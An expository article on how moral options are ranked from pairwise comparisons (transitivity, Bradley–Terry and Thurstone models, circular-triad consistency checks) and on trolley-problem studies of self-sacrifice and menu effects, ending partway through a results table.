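# How moral options are ranked from pairwise comparisons and how the rankings are tested

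## From pairwise judgements to a ranking

Pairwise comparison is a method for measuring judgements. A person compares options two at a time and says which of each pair is better (or heavier, or more beautiful, or more wrong). A researcher then uses the answers to rank the whole set from best to worst, with ties allowed. *Inconsistency in the ordinal pairwise comparisons method with and without ties* (Kułakowski, 2017) traces the method to Ramon Llull, a thirteenth-century thinker who proposed a voting system in which electors compared candidates for office in pairs. The Marquis de Condorcet rediscovered it in the eighteenth century, and in the 1920s the American psychologist Louis Thurstone began to use it to measure how far apart two options are, as well as which one ranks higher.

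The main attraction of paired comparison is that people find it easier to compare two things than to rank a list (Cattelan, 2012, *Models for Paired Comparison Data*). In a moral dilemma, many people could say which of two acts is worse, but hardly anyone could rate how wrong an act is on a scale from one to a hundred.

The trolley problem is a thought experiment in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people on a track. In one version, a bystander can let the five die, save them by doing something that kills one other person, or stop the trolley with his own body and die himself. These three options make three pairs, so comparing them all takes three questions: is it better to kill one or to let five die, to die oneself or to kill one, and to die oneself or to let five die? The three answers may not form a consistent ranking.

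### When a ranking exists

Suppose a judge holds that dying oneself is better than killing one, and that killing one is better than letting five die. If her judgements form a ranking, the last pair is already settled: dying oneself must be better than letting five die. The principle at work is transitivity: if x equals or beats y, and y equals or beats z, then x must also equal or beat z. A judge who gives the opposite answer on the last pair has produced a cycle, and no ordering can accommodate her, because whichever option goes at the top, she has judged some other option better. (Philosophers dispute whether moral betterness has to be transitive at all, chiefly over cases that set a few great harms against many small ones.)

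A ranking also needs completeness, which means that any two options can be compared, if only as equally good. A utility function assigns numbers to options so that one option gets at least as high a number as another exactly when the judge thinks it at least as good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) states that, for a finite set of options, such a function exists exactly when the judgements are complete and transitive. No numbers can fit a cycle, because an option's number would have to be higher than itself. If the judgements are complete and transitive, each option can be given the number of options it is at least as good as, including itself. The judge above then gives 3 to dying herself, 2 to killing one and 1 to letting five die. These numbers are moral utilities. A higher number means that she thinks the option morally better, not that it is better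 for anyone's welfare, so dying herself can score highest even though it is bad for her.

The scores represent only the order of the options. Scores of 100, 2 and 1 would fit her three judgements equally well, as would −1, −50 and −51. Killing one is exactly halfway between the other two options if the scores are 3, 2 and 1, but almost as bad as letting five die if they are 100, 2 and 1. Her answers give no reason to prefer either set of scores, so it makes no sense to average such scores or to call one option twice as good as another.

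Questionnaires tend to impose completeness on people's preferences rather than find it there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives the example of a person who cannot say whether she prefers the death of two particular acquaintances or the death of a particular friend. She may not have thought about it enough, she may be able to settle it in more than one way, or the two losses may not be comparable. A form that tells her to tick one of two boxes cannot distinguish these cases, because it records only a tick.

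### From frequencies to distances

To learn how much better one option is than another, a researcher needs more than one answer per pair. In a classic study, *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values* (1927), Thurstone gave 266 students at the University of Chicago all 171 possible pairs of 19 offences, from vagrancy to homicide, and told them to underline the more serious offence in each pair. He reasoned that the more unevenly judges split on a pair, the further apart the two offences lie on the scale of seriousness. If 90% of judges call crime A worse than crime B, but only 55% call B worse than C, then the distance between A and B is larger than the distance between B and C.

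Turning this into arithmetic takes a formula that links distance to choice probability, the share of occasions on which a judge picks one option of a pair over the other. The most widely used is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(x) − u(y))))

Here u(x) and u(y) are the utilities of the two options, and exp is the exponential function. The probability depends only on the difference between the utilities. It is 50% when the difference is zero, and it gets closer to 100% as the difference grows but never reaches it.

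Suppose a judge, asked many times, prefers dying oneself to killing one 73% of the time, and killing one to letting five die also 73% of the time. Odds of 73 to 27 are about 2.7 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 2.7 is about 1, so each step is a difference of about one unit of utility. The utilities might be 2, 1 and 0. Dying oneself is then two units above letting five die, so the formula predicts that the judge will prefer it 1 / (1 + exp(−2)), or about 88%, of the time. Multiplying the odds gives the same result, since 2.7 times 2.7 is about 7.3, and odds of 7.3 to 1 are about 88%. If the judge actually prefers dying oneself to letting five die only 60% of the time, the prediction is wrong and the Bradley–Terry scale does not fit her, although her majority choices still form a consistent ranking.

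In *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, Thurstone supposed that a judge's impressions of an option vary around a typical value in a bell curve, and that on each occasion she picks whichever option strikes her as better. If the impressions of the two options vary independently, the probability of choosing x over y is the area under a standard normal curve up to the point (mean of x − mean of y) / √(σx² + σy²), where the two σ's measure how widely the impressions of each option vary. In the simplest version, all options have the same σ. Given the same two figures of 73%, this version predicts 89% for the third pair, one point away from Bradley–Terry. Such close agreement is typical. As Cattelan sets out, the two models use the same formula with different curves, and *Bayesian Paired-Comparison with the bpcs Package* (2021) describes their estimates as nearly identical. Researchers often choose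 Bradley–Terry because it is easier to compute.

Thurstone tested the scale of crimes by using the scale values and scatters to calculate what percentage of students should call one crime worse than another. He calculated that 83% should call seduction worse than forgery, and 82% had. For other pairs the calculation was off by 6 or 7 percentage points, and for a few by 8 or 9. The data were less consistent at the top of the scale. When students compared homicide and rape directly, 56% called homicide worse, but rape ranked higher once Thurstone placed each offence by its comparisons with all the others. He allowed that this might be mere unreliability, but it shows that a fitted scale can put two offences in the opposite order from the one most people chose when comparing them directly.

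Thurstone's theory was about one person judging the same pair repeatedly, but his data came from 266 people judging each pair once. To apply the theory to these data, he had to assume that opinions in a group scatter in the same bell-shaped way as one person's repeated judgements. He knew this was a weak point, but thought the assumption safe unless odd biases about certain features of the options divided the judges into camps. One would expect such splits over moral dilemmas. If 73% of a group prefer dying themselves to killing one person, every member may be entirely sure of their answer, and the 73% then measures how many people are on each side, not how strongly any of them feels. Majority preferences can also form a cycle even when every member has a ranking, which is a problem for surveys of whole populations.

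The method infers the strength of a preference from how inconsistently a judge chooses, so it also can't measure the strength of a preference that never varies. If a judge prefers dying to killing one person every time, no finite difference in utility fits, because the curve reaches 100% only at infinity.

Gambles offer another method, which Frank Ramsey suggested in 1926 and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed in 1944. The judge's best option, here dying herself, is assigned 1, and her worst, letting five die, is assigned 0. She then compares killing one for certain with a lottery in which she dies with some probability and otherwise lets five die. The probability is adjusted until she finds the two equally good. If that happens at 3/4, killing one has a utility of 3/4. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy does the same calculation with holiday destinations and notes that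 1, 4 and 5 would work as well as 0, 3/4 and 1, because only the zero point and the size of the unit are arbitrary. The distances between these utilities are therefore meaningful, unlike those between ordinal numbers. The method assumes that the judge values a lottery at the average of its prizes, weighted by their chances. Someone who thinks it wrong to gamble with lives at all would violate that assumption without being confused.

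### How much a consistency check proves

The obvious way to check whether answers are consistent before fitting a scale is to look for cycles. With three options, this check is weak. Three pairs with two possible answers each make 8 patterns, of which 6 are rankings and 2 are cycles, so a respondent who tosses a coin for every answer passes 75% of the time. If 95% of a survey's respondents are transitive on three options, a fifth of all respondents could still have been tossing coins. The check quickly becomes stricter as options are added.

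| Options | Pairs | Possible answer patterns | Strict rankings | Chance that random answers pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 8 | 6 | 75% |
| 4 | 6 | 64 | 24 | 37.5% |
| 5 | 10 | 1,024 | 120 | 11.7% |
| 6 | 15 | 32,768 | 720 | 2.2% |
| 7 | 21 | 2,097,152 | 5,040 | 0.24% |

These figures assume that the respondent must choose. If "equally good" is also allowed as an answer, three options give 27 patterns, of which 13 are consistent, so random answers pass a little under half the time. With four options and forced choices, at most two of the four triples can be inconsistent, but Kułakowski shows that all four can be when ties are allowed. However, if ties are forbidden, a judge who thinks all three options in a triple are equally bad, and guesses as instructed, will produce a cycle a quarter of the time without holding any cyclical view.

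With seven options, a pass-or-fail test is too blunt, because one careless answer among 21 can spoil the ranking. In 1940, Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith proposed instead counting circular triads, which are sets of three options whose comparisons form a cycle. The count requires only the number of comparisons each option wins. In a consistent triple, exactly one option beats the other two, so an option that wins s comparisons is the top of s(s − 1)/2 consistent triples. The number of circular triads is the total number of triples minus the sum of s(s − 1)/2 over all options.

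One of their examples was a dog choosing among six foods, two at a time. *Circular Triads (Intransitive Cycles)*, a manual page for the statistics language R, includes the data.

| Food | Chosen over | Wins (s) | s(s − 1)/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meat | biscuit, chocolate, pear, cheese | 4 | 6 |
| Chocolate | biscuit, apple, pear, cheese | 4 | 6 |
| Biscuit | apple, pear | 2 | 1 |
| Pear | apple, cheese | 2 | 1 |
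| Cheese | biscuit, apple | 2 | 1 |
| Apple | meat | 1 | 0 |

Six foods make 20 triples. The last column adds up to 15, so the other 5 are circular triads. Six options can produce at most 8 (the maximum is n(n² − 4)/24 when the number of options, n, is even and n(n² − 1)/24 when it is odd). Kendall's coefficient of consistency is 1 minus the ratio of actual circular triads to the maximum, so the dog scores 1 − 5/8, or 0.375, on a scale from 0 to 1.

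The manual page labels this "moderate consistency", which overstates it. Random choices give any triple a one-in-four chance of being circular, so they would also produce 5 circular triads out of 20 on average. However, four of the dog's five cycles include the same odd choice, apple over meat. Reversing it would cut the count to 1 and raise the coefficient to 0.875, so a single mistake can account for several circular triads.

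Cycles can also appear when a single scale fits a judge's choices. The earlier judge, with probabilities of 73%, 73% and 88%, fits the Bradley–Terry model exactly. If she judges each pair once, with independent answers, her ordinary wavering will still produce a cycle about 13% of the time. One cycle from one person is therefore poor evidence that she has no ranking, so the stricter experiments repeat every pair many times and apply probabilistic tests. A test can also miss comparisons that no single scale fits. In simulations, *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (2026) found that a test built on circular triads had limited power to detect them, because it relies on discrepancies within separate groups of three.

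### A ranking, a stable ranking, a moral ranking

A judge whose answers form a ranking may not give the same ranking again. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference between coherence and stability with two imaginary judges. One draws up a new random ranking on each run and answers every question according to it, so its answers never contain cycles but its rankings are unstable. The other gives the same answers on every run, including the same cycles, so it is stable but incoherent. In the paper's experiments, three small language models compared homeless households for housing and emergency patients for treatment. A Llama model had the highest coefficient of consistency on all four datasets, but a Qwen model gave the rankings that agreed best from one run to the next on all four.

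With people, the simplest measure is response stability, or how often someone gives the same answer when shown the same pair again. A ranking can also change when the set of available options changes. Someone who prefers killing one person to letting five die when those are the only choices may reverse that order when sacrificing themselves is a third option. This is called menu dependence, and pairwise comparisons cannot reveal it because they never present all three options together.

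Even when pairwise comparisons yield a stable ranking, it may not be a moral one. A respondent who always picks the label that comes first in the alphabet will put dying oneself above killing one and killing one above letting five die. This matches the ranking of the judge in the example, but the respondent reached it without considering anyone's death. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do large language models rank moral values?* that an ordering is necessary but not sufficient for saying that a language model weighs moral considerations, because a process with no moral content could have produced it. If a story meant to illustrate disloyalty also describes a milder wrong than the story it is paired with, the answer may reflect severity more than loyalty. Even a ranking that accurately records people's moral opinions doesn't show that those opinions are right. Thurstone said that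 he was measuring how serious his students judged crimes to be, and that they might be quite wrong.

### Better, permissible, should and would

The ranking also depends heavily on how the question is worded. Researchers have asked which option is better, which is permissible, what the person in the story should do, and what the respondent would do. One person can coherently order the options differently for each question, so the answers are not interchangeable.

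| Question | One person's possible answer |
|---|---|
| Which is morally better? | Die oneself, then kill one, then let five die |
| Which is permissible? | All three, so no order among them |
| What should the bystander do? | Kill one, then die oneself, then let five die |
| What would you do? | Let five die, then kill one, then die oneself |

There is nothing odd about this person. She admires self-sacrifice most, but she does not think anyone can be expected to die for strangers, so she advises sacrificing one person to save the five. She would not condemn a bystander who did nothing, and she suspects that she would freeze in that situation herself.

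Permissibility differs most from the rest because it applies to options one at a time. "Better" compares options, while "permissible", like "good", requires a threshold on the scale above which acts are acceptable, and pairwise comparisons cannot supply one. Cattelan notes that the scale has no origin, so two people can give identical answers on every pair even if one likes all the items and the other dislikes them all. Likewise, two judges can agree on the order of the three trolley options while one thinks every option permissible and the other thinks every option wrong. Shallow, Iliev and Medin (2011), in *Trolley problems in context*, asked students how far they approved of pushing a man off a bridge to save five people. In one set of options, pushing got a better average rating than doing nothing, but the students still disapproved of it. A researcher who saw only the order might have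 reported that they approved of pushing.

The word "would" raises a different problem. Some economists have treated preference as nothing more than a pattern of choice, so whatever a person would pick is what she prefers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers take preference to be a judgement that explains choices, which means someone can choose what she thinks worse, for instance out of fear. Of the three options, dying oneself is the one where fear is most likely to affect the choice. A survey question that uses "would" also records a person's forecast, made safely at a screen, of what she would do in front of a trolley, rather than her actual behaviour.

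## Letting five die, killing one or dying oneself

The trolley case with three options comes from the American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson. In 1985 she tried to explain why a bystander may turn a runaway trolley away from five people and onto one, but may not push a man off a footbridge to stop it. In *Turning the Trolley* (2008) she used the three-option case to argue that the bystander may not turn the trolley either, which left no difference to explain. But according to Di Nucci, in *Self-Sacrifice and the Trolley Problem*, about 90% of respondents to the Moral Sense Test, an online survey by the psychologist Marc Hauser, thought it permissible to turn the trolley.

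### Thomson's argument

Thomson gives the bystander an extra track, so he can let the five die, turn the trolley right and kill one workman, or turn it left and kill himself. Rechnitzer (2022), in *Turning the trolley with reflective equilibrium*, reconstructs her argument step by step. A bystander who could save the five by dying may not save them by killing the workman instead. He does not have to die for them either, because morality does not demand that much, so he may let the five die.

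Thomson then removes the extra track, leaving the ordinary two-option case. Some bystanders would not have turned the trolley onto themselves even if they could. A bystander like this who turns it onto the workman makes him die for a good deed that the bystander would refuse to die for, and Thomson thinks the bystander cannot "decently regard himself as entitled" to do so. Other bystanders would have been willing to die. She argues that they are not permitted to turn the trolley either, because the workman has no duty to be so altruistic and they cannot assume that he would consent. Every bystander is either willing or unwilling to die, so on her argument no bystander is permitted to turn the trolley.

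The judgements that Thomson starts from are hard to rank. Most people think a bystander may either let five die or kill one workman to save them. He may also either let the five die or save them by dying himself. But if he is going to save the five, and can do it by killing the workman or by dying, he must die. Suppose two acts are equally good whenever he may do either. Then killing the workman and dying are each as good as letting the five die, so they should be as good as each other. This contradicts the judgement that he must die rather than kill the workman.

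Thomson avoids the problem by giving up the first judgement, which ranks killing one below the two permissible acts. The alternative is to say that two permissible acts need not be equally good, because people may be free to do less than the best. Shaver (2011), in *Thomson's Trolley Switch*, takes this view and ranks dying oneself best, killing one second and letting five die worst. He argues that someone who declines to do the best thing should do the second best, so a bystander who is too scared to die may still turn the trolley onto the workman.

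Shaver's main objection is that Thomson confuses a person's character with the rightness of what he does. A man who would not accept even a blackened toenail to save five lives can hardly feel entitled to blacken someone else's, but he ought to do it if that is the only way to save the five. Likewise, a president who dodged the draft may be in no position to lecture anyone about service, but whether he should introduce a draft depends on the reasons for and against it. In the trolley case, the hypocrisy of killing the workman counts against turning the trolley, but the five deaths count against doing nothing, and Shaver thinks the deaths are more serious.

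The toenail example shows that a bystander may sometimes impose a cost he would be unwilling to bear himself. It less clearly settles the trolley case, where the cost is a life. One could amend Thomson's principle so that a bystander may impose only those costs he would have had a duty to bear himself. That would permit imposing the cost in the toenail example but not killing the one person in the trolley case. Shaver considers this version and replies that people are surer that they may turn the trolley than they are of the principle. This is true of most people, but it will not move anyone Thomson has already persuaded.

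William FitzPatrick objects that fairness requires less than Thomson supposes. On his account, the bystander treats the workman as an equal if he accepts that the workman could have killed him had their positions been reversed. In a later chapter, *Trolleys and Double Effect in Experimental Ethics*, Di Nucci calls this the law of the jungle, since it lets whoever happens to be standing at the switch kill the other. He thinks Thomson's argument rests on a more radical claim, that dying for strangers has no moral value. Thomson does write that she would not be proud of her children if they valued their lives so little. If Di Nucci is right about her, she would not rank dying oneself first, even though she permits it. She and Shaver would then agree on only one of the three pairs, ranking dying above killing the workman.

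### What first choices leave out

Bryce Huebner and Marc Hauser (2011) put the three options to respondents to the Moral Sense Test. In their scenario, a man called Jesse stands by a switch as an empty boxcar rolls towards five people. One person is walking along the right-hand side track, and Jesse's foot is stuck in the left-hand one. In one version the question was "What should Jesse do?", and in another the story was about "you".

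| Answer | Jesse | You |
|---|---|---|
| Kill the one | 43% | 48% |
| Die oneself | 38% | 33.7% |
| Do nothing | 18.7% | 18.2% |

Huebner and Hauser took these figures as evidence against Thomson because fewer than a fifth of people chose to do nothing. Many more should have done so if the option of dying themselves makes people see how hypocritical it is to kill someone else. Di Nucci points out that the figures can also support Thomson, since nearly 60% did not choose to kill the one, whereas only about 10% had objected to doing so in the ordinary case.

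His comparison mixes two questions, however, since the 10% came from asking what is permissible and the 60% from asking what Jesse should do. To measure how much such wording matters, Sheskin and Baumard (2016), in *Switching Away from Utilitarianism*, gave 100 Americans the ordinary two-option case. They asked some whether turning the trolley was morally acceptable and others whether it was morally required. In the first group 70% said it was acceptable, but in the second only 36% said it was required. In a follow-up experiment, 92% said it was required to turn the trolley onto an empty track, so the 36% does not reflect a general reluctance to call anything a duty. Because each person answered only one question, the results don't show directly how many people think turning the trolley in the original case is acceptable but optional. If everyone who thinks it required also thinks it acceptable,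 the share is about a third.

There is also a problem with using first choices to infer a ranking at all. A respondent who says that Jesse should die has put dying above killing one and above doing nothing, but has given no opinion on which of those two is worse. Shaver would choose to die and then, failing that, to kill the workman. Someone who thinks that killing is always worse than letting die could make the same first choice and then let the five die. The answers to the Jesse version therefore fix only a range for each pair, even assuming that every respondent has a strict ranking:

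| Judgement | Smallest possible share | Largest possible share |
|---|---|---|
| Killing one is better than dying oneself | 43% | 62% |
| Killing one is better than letting five die | 43% | 81% |
| Dying oneself is better than letting five die | 38% | 81% |

Every range includes 50%, so the survey does not show which option the majority prefers in any pair, or even that the majority preferences form a ranking. Suppose that everyone who chose killing one would rank dying second, everyone who chose dying would rank letting five die second, and everyone who chose letting five die would rank killing one second. Then about 62% would prefer killing one to dying, 81% would prefer dying to letting five die, and 57% would prefer letting five die to killing one. The majority preferences would form a cycle, even though each person's ranking is consistent. There is no particular reason to think that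 people's second choices follow this pattern, but Huebner and Hauser's figures do not rule it out.

### Asking about self-sacrifice first

Thomson thinks that considering the three-option case should change people's minds about the ordinary two-option case. A single question cannot test this, so in December 2011 Di Nucci ran an online survey of 152 people that varied which case came first. One group answered the self-sacrifice version, in Huebner and Hauser's "you" wording, and then the two-option case. Another group answered the two-option case first. A control group began with a three-option case that had a second stranger on the left-hand track, so self-sacrifice was not an option.

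| Question asked first | People | Would turn the trolley in the two-option case |
|---|---|---|
| Three options, including dying oneself | 75 | 38.7% |
| The two-option case itself | 45 | 66.7% |
| Three options, with a second stranger | 32 | 56.3% |

Di Nucci concludes that the option of self-sacrifice makes most people give up the view that one may turn the trolley, "exactly as Thomson had predicted". The percentages correspond to 29 of 75 people, 30 of 45 and 18 of 32. The 28-point gap between the first two groups is very unlikely to be chance (z is about 3.0 and p about 0.003), but answering any three-option question beforehand could have produced it. He included the control group for this reason, and the 17.6-point difference from that group is much weaker evidence (z is about 1.7 and p about 0.09). The data are compatible with a true effect of self-sacrifice anywhere from about −3 to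 38 points.

Di Nucci admits in a footnote that this comparison is not statistically significant and that this weakens his claim, but the body of the paper treats the matter as settled. The control group of 32 was too small, since he would have needed about 120 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size. The group sizes of 75, 45 and 32 are also strange. If each person had been equally likely to land in each group, a split this uneven would happen in fewer than one in ten thousand surveys. Either he set unequal chances or many people dropped out, and if they dropped out, the groups may have differed from the start.

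The answers to the self-sacrifice version suggest a more mundane explanation, which is that most people who saw it first may simply have repeated their answer in the two-option case. Half of them (37 of 74) said they should do nothing, compared with 18.2% of Huebner and Hauser's respondents to the same wording. Another 26 chose to kill the one and 11 chose to die. In the two-option case, 29 of the same group turned the trolley, only three more than had chosen to kill the one. Di Nucci gives totals for each question and not each person's pair of answers, so it is impossible to tell how many repeated themselves. The pairs would also have allowed a better test of Thomson's argument, because her charge of hypocrisy applies only to people who would not die themselves.

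He asked "What should you do?", so the 61% who did not turn the trolley were saying that they should do nothing. He reports this as a judgement that turning it is not permissible, which is a stronger claim. He also argues that even if the results do not support Thomson, they show that the usual judgement about the ordinary case depends heavily on what people have just read. This fallback claim is better supported. It matters for ranking the three options from pairwise answers, because people may compare killing one with letting five die differently if they have first been asked about dying themselves.

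### Dying oneself compared with killing someone else

Huebner and Hauser's respondents were somewhat more likely to choose the stranger's death than their own. In an earlier set of 24 dilemmas, Moore, Clark and Kane (2008) found that people approved more of killing someone when it would save their own life as well as others. Sachdeva, Iliev and colleagues (2015), in *The Role of Self-Sacrifice in Moral Dilemmas*, doubted that people are as selfish as these results suggest. In the dilemmas of Moore and colleagues, the person deciding belonged to the endangered group, so the answers could reflect loyalty to the group rather than self-interest. Huebner and Hauser had used only a switch and offered all three options at once, and nobody had asked whether people would rather jump off the footbridge than push someone else.

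Sachdeva and colleagues ran three experiments in which people rated sacrificing one person to save several. In the first, 122 students in India and the United States rated four stories each. The second, with 422 students, mostly Iranian, used seven situations and added the sacrifice of a close relative. In the third, 184 online participants, mainly from India and the United States, saw a drawing of the footbridge from the viewpoint of either the person acting or an outside observer.

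| Situation | Scale | Dying oneself | Sacrificing another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 1 to 6 | 3.87 | 3.98 |
| Footbridge | 1 to 6 | 3.78 | 3.31 |
| Seven mixed situations | −3 to 3 | 0.82 | −0.14 (stranger), −0.67 (relative) |
| Footbridge, first person | 1 to 6 | 4.44 | 3.47 |

People rated self-sacrifice higher than sacrificing a stranger, except when the dilemma involved a switch and, in the last experiment, when participants saw the scene from outside. The low rating for sacrificing a relative shows that people were not simply favoring whichever act meant the greatest loss for the decision-maker, since giving up one's child is presumably a great loss.

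The analysis of the first experiment seems to treat each rating as if it came from a different person, though each student gave four. For the second experiment, Sachdeva and colleagues report no difference between the countries, but the test values they print (F = 9.05 for country and F = 4.16 for its interaction with the victim) would normally count as significant. The preference for self-sacrifice in the second experiment is much too large for these problems to matter (F = 30.3). The difference between the switch and footbridge cases in the first experiment is more fragile (p = 0.035).

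Thomson's bystander stands at a switch, and in switch cases these participants had no preference between dying and killing. The experiments therefore limit Huebner and Hauser's result to cases of that kind rather than overturn it, and Sachdeva and colleagues say that the findings need not conflict. Participants rated only the sacrifices and never rated letting five die, so the averages cannot show where doing nothing would rank.

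High ratings for self-sacrifice do not mean that people would go through with it. In *Contemplating the Ultimate Sacrifice*, Swann, Gómez and colleagues (2014) start from the observation that most people acknowledge the virtue of dying to save others but few endorse doing it. In seven experiments, they examined what leads some people to endorse sacrificing themselves to save five members of their country.

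Other researchers have studied whether people who would sacrifice others for the greater good would also sacrifice themselves. In his doctoral thesis, *Cognitive Reflection Drives Utilitarian Judgment in Self-Sacrificial and Other-Sacrificial Dilemmas*, Simpson (2024) calls these two tendencies other-sacrificial and self-sacrificial utilitarianism. Someone might choose to die because five lives outweigh one, or because they are generous to others whatever the numbers. To estimate such motives separately, Simpson used a technique called process dissociation. He scored each person on utilitarianism and altruism in self-sacrificial dilemmas, and on utilitarianism and deontology (roughly, unwillingness to do certain acts whatever the outcome) in dilemmas about sacrificing others.

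People who did well on the cognitive reflection test, a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers, scored higher on both kinds of utilitarianism. Scores on both also rose when Simpson told participants to rely on reason, and people with higher scores on either kind gave more money to a common pool in a group game. In the combined data from four studies, with 1,418 people in all, he found a cluster of participants who scored high on both. These people presumably think that killing one and dying oneself are each better than letting five die. But their scores do not show which of the two sacrifices they think is better, and Thomson's argument depends on that comparison.

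### Three questions for one person

To find a ranking, a researcher would have to ask the same person about all three pairs. Suppose a respondent, Ruth, thinks dying for the five would be right but knows she would not manage it.

| Pair | What should you do? | What would you do? |
|---|---|---|
| Let five die or kill one | Kill one | Kill one |
| Let five die or die oneself | Die oneself | Let five die |
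| Kill one or die oneself | Die oneself | Kill one |

Each column gives a consistent ranking. Suppose a careless questionnaire asks Ruth what she *should* do about the first pair, what she *would* do about the second, and what she *should* do about the last. Her answers form a cycle, because she prefers killing one to letting five die, letting five die to dying, and dying to killing one. Someone who saw only these three answers might report that she has no coherent moral ranking. Her moral ranking is coherent, but she would let five people die rather than give up her own life, even though she thinks she should give it up.

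Even if every question says "should", Ruth may slip into predicting what she would do when her own life is at stake, particularly in the pair where the alternative is just to stand still. A researcher who finds a cycle can check for this by asking all three pairs again, once with "should" and once with "would". If the cycle remains when Ruth is clearly answering about what she should do, it is more likely to be a real failure of transitivity.

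The choice between killing one and dying oneself is also hard to ask about on its own. In Thomson's case the trolley is heading for the five, and turning it would kill either the workman or the bystander. Without the five, the trolley has to be heading for one of those two. If it is heading for the workman, a bystander who does nothing lets him die rather than killing him. If it is heading for the bystander, turning it means killing a man to save one's own life. The difference matters to people. When Sheskin and Baumard asked whether it was acceptable to switch a trolley from one person to another, only 28% said yes in one experiment and 22% in the next. It would be better to keep the five on the track and tell respondents that the bystander is going to save them, so that respondents only have to decide which way he should turn the trolley.

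The closest published design is an experiment in which Fernández-Sanz, Romero-Rivas and Rodriguez-Cuadrado (2022, *Child, would you sacrifice yourself?*) gave seven dilemmas to 85 pupils aged 9 to 12 at a bilingual school in Madrid. One trolley dilemma offered a choice between five deaths and one. In another, the child would die unless they pulled a lever that killed five people instead. Other dilemmas had all three options, including a footbridge dilemma in which the child could do nothing, push someone or jump. No dilemma offered a straight choice between killing one person and dying oneself, and the results are totals for each dilemma, not rankings for each child.

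The experiment tested whether the language of the question changes the answer. Children who answered in English, their second language, chose to sacrifice themselves more often than those who answered in Spanish, and an earlier study of adults found the same. Milczarski (2024) found no such effect in three experiments, so the effect is uncertain.

No published study appears to have put all three pairs to the same people. The existing data include first choices, approval ratings and answers to separate pairs, but they do not test whether anyone's judgements of Thomson's three options are transitive.

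## Pushing or switching, with other options and other questions

Suppose someone would rather switch the trolley onto one person than do nothing, and would rather do nothing than push a man off the footbridge. If she could do any of the three, a researcher would expect her to switch. This prediction relies on the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that the order of two options does not depend on which other options are available. If the principle fails, even consistent answers about pairs may give the wrong prediction for a choice among three.

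The psychologist Duncan Luce set out a numerical version in 1959, in which the odds of choosing one option over another stay the same in every menu. It extends the Bradley–Terry model to menus of any size:

P(x from a menu) = exp(u(x)) / the sum of exp(u) over all options in the menu

For a judge with utilities of 2, 1 and 0 for the three options, the formula predicts that she will choose them 66.5%, 24.5% and 9% of the time, respectively. The odds between the top two are 2.7 to 1, the same as when she compared only those two.

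The formula goes wrong when options are nearly identical. Suppose 73% of people turn a trolley onto a side track with one person on it, and the rest do nothing. If a second, identical side track is added with another person on it, the formula predicts that 84% will turn the trolley onto one of the side tracks, even though the extra track gives people no more reason to act. Huebner and Hauser tested this kind of case, and according to Shallow and colleagues, the second track made people less likely to act.

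### A switch that kills two people or four

Shallow and colleagues told 168 students about a runaway trolley heading for five people. Depending on the version, a man called John could do nothing, push someone off a bridge, or throw a switch that would kill either two people or four. Each student saw one of five sets of options and rated every option in it on a scale from −3 (disapprove) to +3 (approve) that had no zero.

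| Options shown | Students | Push (1 dies) | Switch | Do nothing (5 die) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push or do nothing | 43 | −0.70 | | 0.19 |
| Switch killing two, or do nothing | 42 | | 1.07 | −0.40 |
| Switch killing four, or do nothing | 19 | | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| Push, switch killing two, or do nothing | 43 | −1.33 | −0.95 | 0.23 |
| Push, switch killing four, or do nothing | 21 | −0.24 | −0.57 | −0.86 |

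Students approved of pushing less when the added switch killed two people, and more when it killed four. Shallow and colleagues explain this with the similarity effect, which is known from consumer research. Imagine a buyer torn between a Toyota Prius, which uses less fuel, and a Ford Focus, which costs less. A Honda Insight, slightly cheaper than the Prius and slightly thirstier, will compete mainly with the Prius, so the Focus comes out ahead. Likewise, a switch that kills two is close to pushing in the number of deaths and takes approval from it, while a switch that kills four is close to doing nothing. (This is different from the habit of ignoring small differences between similar options, which can produce cycles.)

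Pushing scored higher than doing nothing only in the set where the switch kills four, the reverse of their order in the two-option set. The article's text places this reversal in the other three-option set, but the means it reports show it in this one. The reversal may be due to chance, since the gap was 0.62 points among 21 students. The difference in approval of pushing between the two three-option sets is more reliable (p = 0.02). Compared with the two-option set, approval of pushing fell in one three-option set and rose in the other, but neither change is convincing by itself (the standard errors give a p of about 0.14 for the fall and 0.39 for the rise).

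In the clearest reversal, students rated the switch that kills two people well above doing nothing when those were the only options, and well below it once pushing was added. Similarity could explain this, but so could the simpler idea that killing two people looks worse when there is a way to kill only one. Shallow and colleagues reject the simpler idea because it implies that pushing should gain approval in both three-option sets, and pushing lost approval in one. That loss could be chance, so the simpler idea is still possible.

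Because different students saw different sets, the experiment did not observe any individual changing her ranking. It compared the average ratings of different groups.

### Unger's longer menus

In 1996 the philosopher Peter Unger argued that two-option cases mislead people into thinking it is wrong to kill a heavy man to stop a trolley from hitting a group of people. He predicted that if people could also save the group in ways that would kill more people, they would come to prefer killing the heavy man to doing nothing.

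Wiegmann and Meyer (2015), in *When killing the heavy man seems right*, first tested this with Unger's story, in which the heavy man is on roller skates and a remote control sends him into the trolley's path. With only two options, 83% chose to send him, which left little room for additional options to raise that share. They then wrote a new story in which a train is heading for nine workers and an employee, Carl, can do nothing or push one man off a bridge. The longer version added four other ways to stop or divert the train, which would kill two, three, four or five people.

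| Experiment and menu | People | Push | Do nothing | Another option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second experiment, two options | 82 | 56% | 44% | |
| Second experiment, six options | 86 | 52% | 17% | 30% |
| Third experiment, two options, asked first | 85 | 29% | 71% | |
| Third experiment, six options, asked first | 84 | 71% | 14% | 14% |
| Third experiment, two options, asked second | 84 | 74% | 26% | |
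| Third experiment, six options, asked second | 85 | 47% | 38% | 15% |

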